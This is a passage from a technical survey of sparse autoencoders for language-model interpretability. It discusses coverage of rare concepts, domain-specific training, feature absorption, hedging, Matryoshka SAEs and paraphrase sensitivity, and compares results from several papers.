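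A cleaner test would hold the width fixed, vary L0 and the number of training samples separately, and report recovery by frequency. Without that test, the best-supported explanation is that rare features are lost because they contribute little error and provide few examples, and that the sparsity rule changes how rare a feature can be before it is lost. The size of that effect in language models is unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly warns that the results of a simulation with 128 equally frequent features show that recovery is sensitive to sparsity settings but are not evidence about rare concepts in language.

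## Rare concepts in large dictionaries, and training aimed at them

Experiments on synthetic data show that SAEs lose rare features, but they don't show how rare a concept must be before an SAE trained on a real language model lacks a latent for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) estimated this threshold for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its SAEs used the older L1 objective, but later work on rare concepts still starts from its result.

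### The coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the model's middle layer. All three used the same L1 coefficient and averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token.

To check whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to. A human rater judged whether the concept, or a subset of it, was the most important part of any of the five descriptions.

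Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name many streets in them, but the researchers found latents in the largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model had the information, so either the dictionary lacked latents for the other boroughs or the search missed them.

Templeton and colleagues then tested four lists of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger SAEs covered rarer concepts, and coverage began at a similar frequency for all four lists.

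| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly below one token in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below one token in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | slightly below one token in 12 million |

As a rule of thumb, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency is about 1 divided by the number of live latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by that number, the results for the three SAEs fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

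All three SAEs had the same L1 coefficient, so the sparsity penalty can't explain why the smaller ones lacked concepts that the largest one had. Greater width, longer training or both must have recovered them, but the experiment can't separate these effects because the researchers chose the number of training steps to suit each width. The experiment also doesn't show whether the sparsity penalty excluded some of the concepts still missing from the largest SAE.

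The test may have overlooked latents for some of the missing concepts, because it would count a latent as absent if it ranked sixth on the last token or had a poor description. The number of live latents is also uncertain. A working latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample used to identify dead ones, so some of the "dead" latents in the largest SAE may represent very rare concepts.

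### Why the threshold falls with width

Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the most common one. If a dictionary of N latents covers the N most common concepts, as in Michaud and colleagues' simplest model, the rarest concept it covers has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

A similar threshold can arise even if the dictionary covers far fewer than N concepts. In the general version of Michaud and colleagues' model, feature frequencies fall as 1/i^(1+α), where i is a feature's rank. Dividing one feature among n latents reduces its share of the loss as 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features in the best dictionary grows only as

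N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about 5.4 times as many features. The frequency of the rarest feature covered is proportional to 1/N^(1+β), again close to 1/N. The coverage test therefore can't show whether the 12 million live latents represent 12 million concepts or finer divisions of fewer concepts.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, larger SAEs both split existing latents and added new ones. One "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents in the smallest SAE.

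### The cost of a billion latents

For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the rule implies a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest SAE had. If 65% of the latents were again dead, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion in total.

An SAE with even a billion latents would be far larger than many language models. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, the encoder and decoder would together need about 4.6 trillion weights, over a thousand times as many as the model has.

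Templeton and colleagues reason that if every concept needs some fixed number of examples, the training text must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. For example, if an SAE needs 1,000 examples to learn a direction, it needs a trillion tokens to learn a concept that appears once in a billion. Compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, and both would grow, so 83 times as many live latents would take about 7,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model had.

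These figures are rough because they extrapolate a trend measured between 1 million and 12 million live latents. They also concern latents dedicated to a single concept, but an SAE can represent a rare concept through a combination of general ones. In Templeton and colleagues' example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction could then be accurate, but an analyst reading the labels one at a time would find only the general concepts.

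### Choosing the training text

The alternative to a wider dictionary is to make the concept more common in the training text. Suppose a trillion-token corpus mentions a concept 1,000 times, and a search finds 100 million tokens of related text that include every mention. Training on that text alone raises the concept's frequency from one in a billion to one in 100,000. If the rule also holds for selected text, which nobody has established, about 100,000 live latents would be enough.

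Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) built specialized SAEs this way in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with a small seed set of examples from a domain and an SAE trained on general text. They used the seed set to retrieve related text from a large corpus, then continued training the SAE on that text. In the physics experiment, they used a seed set of 9,200 tokens from scientific papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. The SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from Gemma-2b, a small Google model.

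They compared several ways of retrieving text. The older method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the seed set. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector and picks the documents whose vectors are closest to the seed set's, so it can find related text with different wording. SAEs trained on densely retrieved text preserved more of the language model's performance on physics text than SAEs trained on BM25's selection. This was also true on physics questions and answers in a different format, where the SAEs trained on BM25's selection did poorly. Re-ranking the retrieved text by its estimated influence on the SAE's loss for the seed set improved performance only slightly further.

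To see whether the specialized SAE covered rarer concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction most promotes in the model's output. They counted how many physics tokens of each frequency appeared on at least one list. The specialized SAE covered a larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE trained further on general web text. Both had the same width, the same objective and an L0 of 100 on the test text, so the difference came from the training text, not the sparsity constraint. This measure is indirect, because a latent that promotes a rare word does not necessarily fire whenever the corresponding concept is present.

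Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a preliminary test on Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to a dangerous topic in biology, and the most relevant ones concerned harmful or illegal materials in general. After the researchers added synthetic text about the topic to the SAE's training data, the latents most useful for detecting harmful prompts were much more specific. The coverage test left open whether the SAE's training text or the model's determines which concepts get latents, because a concept common in the first is usually common in the second. Here, changing the SAE's text was apparently enough to produce more specific latents.

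### Tilted risk minimization

Within the selected text, some concepts are still much rarer than others, and ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried tilted empirical risk minimization, which replaces the average over a batch of m examples with

tilted loss = (1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₘ)) / m]

Each L is the ordinary SAE loss on one example, including the L1 penalty, and t is the tilt. The tilted loss approaches the average loss in the batch as t approaches zero, and the largest loss as t grows.

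The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient. Example i contributes with weight

e^(tLᵢ) / (e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₘ))

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25. With t = 1, the badly reconstructed example has a weight of 0.71. With t = 5, its weight is over 0.999, so training updates the SAE almost solely to reconstruct that example better.

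Tilting the loss can give a rare concept a large effect on training, but only in batches where the concept appears. In ordinary text, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears in about one of every 244,000 batches of 4,096 tokens. Choosing text where the concept is more common therefore complements tilting. Tilting also gives more weight to any example with a high loss, whatever the reason, so unusual formatting could receive as much weight as a rare concept.

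Muhamed and colleagues tested tilting on its own by training SAEs with 64 latents on a tiny language model that writes children's stories. They set the tilt to a billion, which in effect trains the SAE on the worst example in each batch. The average error was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the largest errors were smaller and the SAEs reconstructed rare tokens better. In the physics experiment, tilting further increased the specialized SAE's coverage of rare tokens and made automatically written descriptions of its latents better at predicting when they fire. Tilted latents tended to fire on a broader range of text. The researchers describe this as higher recall but less fine-grained control, which may suit a search for rare dangers better than precise editing of a model.

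### The gain on Bias in Bios

The best-known result for specialized SAEs is a gain of 12.5 percentage points on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. It came from SAEs trained without tilting.

The classifier in the experiment was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues then switched off the SAE latents that contributed most to this reliance and measured accuracy separately for male and female professors and nurses. The lowest of these four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. To train the specialized SAEs, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of text.

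| SAEs used to edit the classifier | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, cut to 4,096 latents before further training | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The unedited classifier scored 24.4%, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. With full-width SAEs, the gain from specialized text was 12.5 points, but it shrank to half a point after the researchers retrained the edited classifier. With the smaller dictionaries, the gain was still 31.4 points after retraining. Specialized text therefore helped most when the dictionary was small, as one would expect if width was the limiting factor.

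The result shows that specialized SAEs can separate gender from profession more cleanly. But gender is not rare in biographies or general text, so the result is only indirect evidence that these SAEs recover rare concepts. The researchers also used labelled, balanced data to choose which latents to switch off, and an analyst without such labels could not do the same.

### Later domain-specific SAEs

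O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained JumpReLU SAEs from scratch instead of adapting a general SAE. They used activations from two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while the examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

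O'Neill and colleagues also tested how much of each SAE's error a linear function of the original activations could predict. Predictable error suggests the SAE has missed features that are simple directions. The medical SAEs had less error of this kind, and O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because SAEs trained on synthetic data can reconstruct activations well even when their directions match almost none of the true features.

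Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept the general SAE unchanged and trained a small second SAE to predict its errors on domain text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. About five of the second SAE's 1,024 latents were active per token, along with about 50 in the general SAE. On the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B, adding the second SAE raised explained variance from 0.57 to 0.72 for chemistry and from 0.46 to 0.73 for Russian, which was scarce in the general SAE's training text.

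Their comparison on United Nations debates shows what each way of adapting an SAE costs on general text.

| Method | Explained variance, UN debates | Explained variance, general text |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE, unchanged | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| Second SAE trained on the errors | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| 1,024 new latents added to the general SAE | 0.774 | 0.716 |
| Further training of the whole SAE | 0.850 | 0.515 |

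Training the whole SAE further worked best on the debates but made it much worse on general text. The specialized SAEs of Muhamed and colleagues may have the same problem, because they were also made by training the whole SAE further, though on far less text. Training on the errors did barely better than adding new latents. Its clearer advantages are that the new latents were less similar to existing ones and that researchers can add second SAEs for several domains without retraining the first. Koriagin and colleagues did not test whether the new latents correspond to rare concepts, so the evidence is again mainly about reconstruction.

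### What the analyst has to know in advance

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the domain. Templeton and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring an SAE to a linear probe: one training run yields millions of latents, and it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, such as a latent for internal conflict that was active in a case of deception. Targeted training weakens both reasons, because each domain needs its own training run, and an analyst who has already collected examples of a concept could train a probe on them directly. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs may be second-best in that situation.

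Choosing a domain is much easier than listing its concepts. The medical SAEs needed a collection of medical questions, but nobody had to ask for a mononucleosis latent. Five biographies were enough to start the search for Bias in Bios. A contributor to the forum discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* responded to the billion-latent rule with a similar argument, that SAEs find the features of whatever dataset they are given. The contributor cited an SAE trained only on chess.

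This reply works well for medicine or chemistry, where relevant text is easy to recognize and contains the unknown concepts. It is less convincing for a behaviour that nobody has suspected or that has no examples. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed set could make the SAE miss relevant concepts or inherit the seed's biases. They also found that repeated training on the seed examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on text in another format.

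### Faster learning of rare features

Changing the training procedure avoids the need to choose a domain. One such change, tilting, also works on general text, but only for concepts that appear in the batches. Another, the BeFOND method, addresses how quickly an SAE learns rare features, and it recovered them well on synthetic data.

In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often its feature is active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that using the natural gradient instead can cancel this dependence on frequency. The proof treats the estimated activations as fixed and assumes that the method's expected frequencies match those in the data. If the frequencies of 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest-learning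 direction as the fastest. Most SAEs are trained with Adam, for which a simplified analysis gives a factor of at least 128. This slow learning may partly explain why SAEs with enough latents still missed rare features in synthetic data.

On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND dictionaries improved more with width than the standard designs did. As the number of latents rose from 16,384 to 524,288, the accuracy of classifiers using a single BeFOND latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka gained about 0.6 points. The Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 latents reached 77.4% after training on 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many as BeFOND used. BeFOND needs more computation per token because it estimates the latents' activations in repeated steps. The accuracies are averages over many classification tasks, not broken down by concept rarity, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from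 rare concepts.

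## First-letter tests: general concepts absorbed by specific ones

Rare concepts are missing from a dictionary mainly because a latent for them would barely reduce the loss. Common concepts usually get a latent, but it may not fire on all the cases its label covers. One cause is feature absorption, which arises when features form a hierarchy in which one feature (the child) occurs only where a more general one (the parent) also occurs. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S" because the word "short" always starts with S.

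### Why one combined latent is cheaper

Suppose the parent feature P and the child feature C have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. On the token "short", the activation vector is P + C. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents to reproduce this vector, and their activations sum to 2. A single latent pointing along P + C can also reproduce it. Decoder columns have length 1, so this latent's activation is the length of P + C, which is √2, or about 1.41.

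The combined latent saves one active latent only if the parent's latent stays off on "short". If both fired, the reconstruction would include P twice. Training therefore changes the parent latent's encoder so that its pre-activation is the strength of P minus the strength of C. This is 1 on "sand", where the SAE has no more specific latent, and 0 on "short". The parent's latent still looks like a detector for words starting with S, but it now has an exception missing from its label.

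Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that each step towards this arrangement lowers the loss. Let δ measure how far absorption has gone, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). On "short", the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent, whose decoder column is now C + δP, fires at 1. The output is

(1 − δ)P + (C + δP) = P + C

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the sum of the activations, 2 − δ, falls as absorption increases. In the proof, the child's decoder column can have length greater than one. If all columns have length one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1.

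Absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error, so even a very small λ favours it in this setting. A fixed penalty also favours it, because complete absorption lowers the penalty by c on every "short" token. TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them for another feature. In a simulation with 12 features, a BatchTopK SAE showed the same absorption as an L1 SAE.

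A general parent concept is always at least as frequent as its specific child, and usually far more frequent. Yet absorption makes the parent's latent unreliable while the child's keeps working, so sparsity does not always favour frequent concepts. The earlier formula, in which a latent's value rises with frequency, assumed independent features and explains which features get a latent, whereas absorption affects where that latent fires.

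Real features rarely fit the example exactly, so Chanin and colleagues also simulated messier cases. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on samples where both features had strength 1, and didn't fire at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on samples containing both. Absorption can therefore happen without a perfect hierarchy, though it is then often partial.

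### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in a language model using a general concept with known answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word. The model does this task well, so the information must be in its activations. For ground truth, they trained linear probes on the activations at the word's token, and they evaluated everything on words held out from training.

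They then took SAEs from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and for each letter found the latent whose encoder direction best matched that letter's probe. These latents varied widely in precision and recall, and no SAE did as well as the probes.

One SAE in layer 3 had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent did not fire on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. A latent for variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does. It therefore added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

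To test whether the model used this component, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe's direction from that latent's decoder column before setting the latent to zero, the effect almost disappeared. The model was relying on first-letter information that the SAE had stored in a latent for a particular word, where an analyst reading labels would not look for it.

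### Measuring the absorption rate

A latent for a letter can fail to fire without absorption, because some SAEs split the letter between two latents, such as one for words beginning with a capital L and one for words beginning with a small l. Analysts can easily recognise both, so Chanin and colleagues allowed a letter to have several main latents. They kept adding latents to a k-sparse probe as long as each one raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

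Next they collected words that the ordinary probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents fired. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one latent had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than any other (a lead of at least 1.0 on their scale) and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Then

absorption rate = cases of absorption / words the probe correctly assigns to the letter

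The researchers chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and they report that a range of values works about equally well. The measure probably underestimates the absorption rate, since it doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it outputs the answer.

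Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the researchers tested. The paper says only that there were "hundreds" of SAEs, most of them JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. The researchers also trained a few L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption was more frequent in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0.

A wider dictionary has latents for rarer, more specific concepts, but each of them can take over cases from a general one. Because widening the dictionary makes the problem worse, limited capacity is unlikely to explain the missed words. The evidence points to the sparsity constraint, as the proof predicts.

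Raising L0 reduces absorption, but it also makes the first-letter latents fire on more words that start with other letters. Their average F1 score was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied by letter, and latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

First letters are an unusually clean case because a word's spelling determines its first letter, so the general concept always applies when the specific one does. Absorption rates for concepts such as "harmful request" could be quite different. Absorption also differs from the mechanism that hides behaviours a model spreads over many weak directions, because here a simple probe easily finds a direction for the general concept.

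### When children collapse into the parent

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the opposite outcome, in which several specific concepts collapse into one general latent. They derive the penalty at which this collapse gives a lower loss than keeping the concepts separate.

In their model, a parent such as "fruit" has a direction v of length one. Each child, such as "apple" or "pear", has the direction v + αr, where r is a direction of its own, perpendicular to v and to the other children's. The number α measures how much the children differ. The penalty λ is a fixed amount for each active latent, like c in the earlier JumpReLU formula. If k children are active at once, an SAE can use one latent for each child, or a single parent latent firing at strength k:

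k child latents: no error and k active latents, so the cost is λk

one parent latent: an error of α²k and one active latent, so the cost is α²k + λ

The two costs are equal when λ(k − 1) = α²k, which gives the boundary

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Above this value, the single parent latent gives a lower loss. With α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows. If only one child is active, the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because both options use one latent and the parent leaves an error. The collapse therefore requires siblings that occur together, but many siblings in language exclude each other.

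The child latents in this comparison include the parent's direction v, so Chanin and colleagues would describe them as having absorbed the parent. In the simplified model, a low penalty leaves the general concept represented only within specific latents, while a high penalty replaces those latents with a general one. Zhang and colleagues' formula does not cover a dictionary of combined latents for particular groups of children, which might achieve an even lower value of the objective.

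On synthetic data, the formula predicted the changeover to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. This is a weak test, because it compared the losses of the same two options on random samples. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the changeover came within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is more indirect. The SAEs for Pythia-160M use TopK, so they have no λ to compare with the boundary. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated a boundary for each of many word families and tested whether it predicted how much better the dictionary's directions matched the parent than the children. On families held out for a final test, the correlations were strong and had the expected sign, at −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. But their preregistered test, based on which latent fired most strongly, gave a correlation of +0.41 instead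 of the negative one they predicted, and it fell to near zero after they controlled for family size. The formula is correct for its two options, but it has not yet been shown to govern real dictionaries.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow dictionaries, which might have less absorption than wide ones, have a different problem. When an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, it can reduce reconstruction error by mixing part of the other feature into that latent.

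In one example, an SAE has a single latent for a parent feature and its child. The parent occurs alone on 30% of samples and with the child on another 10%, and both have strength 1. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child on 10% of samples, and the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts until the child's direction has about 30% of the parent's weight, the error falls to about 0.07. The tilted latent reconstructs samples with only the parent slightly worse, but the gain on samples with both features outweighs this.

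Raising the L1 penalty does not correct the tilt, because the child never occurs without the parent and so never makes the latent fire on extra samples. It also does not help when two features tend to exclude each other, where the latent picks up a negative amount of the missing feature. A strong L1 penalty prevented mixing only in a simulation where the two features were positively correlated but the second could also occur alone.

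| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Sparsity constraint | Reconstruction error, with too few latents |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, or close to it | Any correlation |
| Features that have a latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different | The same |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the extra training should remove those parts. They therefore measured how far the old decoder columns shifted along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the shift along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above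 zero with 65,536.

In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to stylesheets in web pages. The original latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The general "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the specific stylesheet concept before the new latent was added.

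Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging does not explain their Pythia results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined closely matched (median cosine similarity 0.94). This check is not convincing, because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so they would still match.

### What happens when L0 is too low

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* gives an example with two features, two latents and a limit of one active latent per token. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with the second on another 40%, always at strength 1. If the latents follow the true feature directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, so the average error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature, with a weight of 0.6 on the first feature and 0.4 on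 the second, reduces the error to 0.154.

The second feature never occurs alone in this example, so it is a child of the first. The SAE could do even better by leaving the first latent as it is and pointing the second along the sum of both features. This would reduce the error to zero and absorb the parent completely. A tight limit on active latents can lead to either problem, depending on how the features are related and where training starts.

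The paper also proves a more general result for SAEs without offsets. Whenever the limit excludes an active feature, slightly tilting some latent that does fire reduces the error, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum and training moves away from it. To test this, the researchers started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8, below the average of two active features. The latents drifted away, adding positive amounts of positively correlated features and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. Uncorrelated features did not mix, probably because trained SAEs have offsets that the proof leaves out.

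In the larger simulation with 11 active features per sample, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true feature directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one on such a plot.

When the researchers trained an SAE with an L0 that was too low and then raised it to 11, many latents remained wrong. Starting with an L0 that was too high and lowering it gave the correct features. An L0 that was too high also did less harm, since many latents were still correct, while one that was too low affected all of them.

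The paper estimates that L0 should be about 200 in Gemma-2-2B, whereas single latents did best below 100 in the first-letter tests. These results seem to conflict, but the estimate rests partly on probes that combined 16 latents over more than 100 tasks. There may be no single right L0, since at 750 some latents appeared to fire too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, held up better than BatchTopK at high L0.

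### Matryoshka SAEs as a remedy

Matryoshka training discourages absorption by penalizing the reconstruction error it causes in the smaller dictionaries. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", this dictionary's reconstruction lacks the "starts with S" direction and its error rises by 1. A latent for "short" in a larger dictionary can't reduce that error, so the general latent has to keep firing to avoid it.

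To test this, Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. They compared it with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width, trained on the same text in the same order. The table gives their results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
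| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

A tenfold reduction in absorption is worth two points of explained variance to anyone who wants to detect general concepts. The loss may not mean the dictionary is worse, since absorption is one way an SAE improves its reconstruction at a fixed L0. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts, for example when removing gender from a classifier of professions. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, they improved or held steady on almost all the tests, while other designs often got worse.

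Matryoshka SAEs do not always have this advantage. On a small model trained on chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Their ranking on synthetic data also differed between studies.

The main theoretical drawback is hedging. Each small nested dictionary is in effect a narrow SAE, so its general latents tend to include parts of specific concepts that have no latent at that level. *Feature Hedging* found that absorption subtracts specific concepts from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds them. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would roughly cancel.

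In their Gemma-2-2B experiments, they multiplied the weight by a constant at each step from the largest of five dictionaries to the smallest. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary about 32% of the largest one's weight, improved single-latent probing and one test of concept isolation while keeping absorption low. However, scores on a closely related test of concept isolation were better with higher multipliers. A simulation also showed that one weight cannot suit every concept. When three children of the same parent had very different frequencies, the best compromise still left slight hedging of the most frequent child and slight absorption by the rarest.

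Bussmann and colleagues had also tried reducing the weight of the small dictionaries, and found more absorption and worse removal of unwanted correlations. They weighted each level in proportion to the number of latents it added. With their usual five levels, that would give the smallest dictionary only about 6% of the largest one's weight. The two results are therefore compatible if a mild reduction helps but a severe one removes the protection against absorption.

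Matryoshka training may also make specific concepts easier to lose. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the smallest dictionary already contains the parent, a separate latent for what distinguishes a child is worthwhile only when λ is below α², which is lower than their ordinary boundary of α²k/(k − 1). The calculation depends on the parent's latent pointing exactly along v, which the training does not guarantee. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the training also does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another run or at another L0.

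The protection also depends on a general concept getting a latent in one of the smaller dictionaries. Those latents go to the features that reduce reconstruction error most, which again favours frequent and strong features. First letters are common enough to get one easily. A concept such as deception is general in meaning but may be rare in the training text. If its latent first appears at the same level as those for particular kinds of deception, the nested loss does nothing to keep it firing on those kinds.

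## Paraphrase tests: rare latents that drop out at the TopK cutoff

Absorption makes a latent miss particular words that its label covers. A latent can also stop firing when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Feature sensitivity measures how reliably a latent survives such a change:

sensitivity = average of P(latent is active on x′) over all texts x on which the latent is active

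Here x′ is a random paraphrase of x. If a latent for harmful requests has a sensitivity of 0.6, it does not activate on 40% of the paraphrases of requests that activate it.

### Earlier measurements

An analyst who reads only the texts on which a latent fires can't see where it should have fired but didn't. In July 2024, Anthropic looked for these misses by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 text snippets for their relevance to concepts such as brain science and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had illustrated each concept with one latent. The latents did not fire on most of the highly relevant snippets. The brain science latent, for example, missed a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through a scar.

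A result like this can also mean that the label is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore worked without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 most interpretable latents fired on at most half of their new passages. Poor passages don't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it.

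Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka. At a fixed width, a higher L0 raised sensitivity. These averages describe fairly common and simple latents, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that had fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs.

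### Rewording texts for GPT-2

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They had GPT-4o paraphrase a set of web texts and checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning. They then averaged each text's token activation vectors, ran the SAE on the average, and compared the active latents before and after paraphrasing. The table shows sensitivity by latent frequency.

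| Share of activation vectors on which the latent is active | 3,072 latents, k = 32 | 12,288 latents, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare (0.5% to 5%) | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| Medium (5% to 50%) | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Common (50% or more) | 0.998 | 0.956 |

Medium-frequency latents lost just as much as rare ones, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss as falling on rare latents while common ones hold steady. The common group in the larger SAE has only 24 latents.

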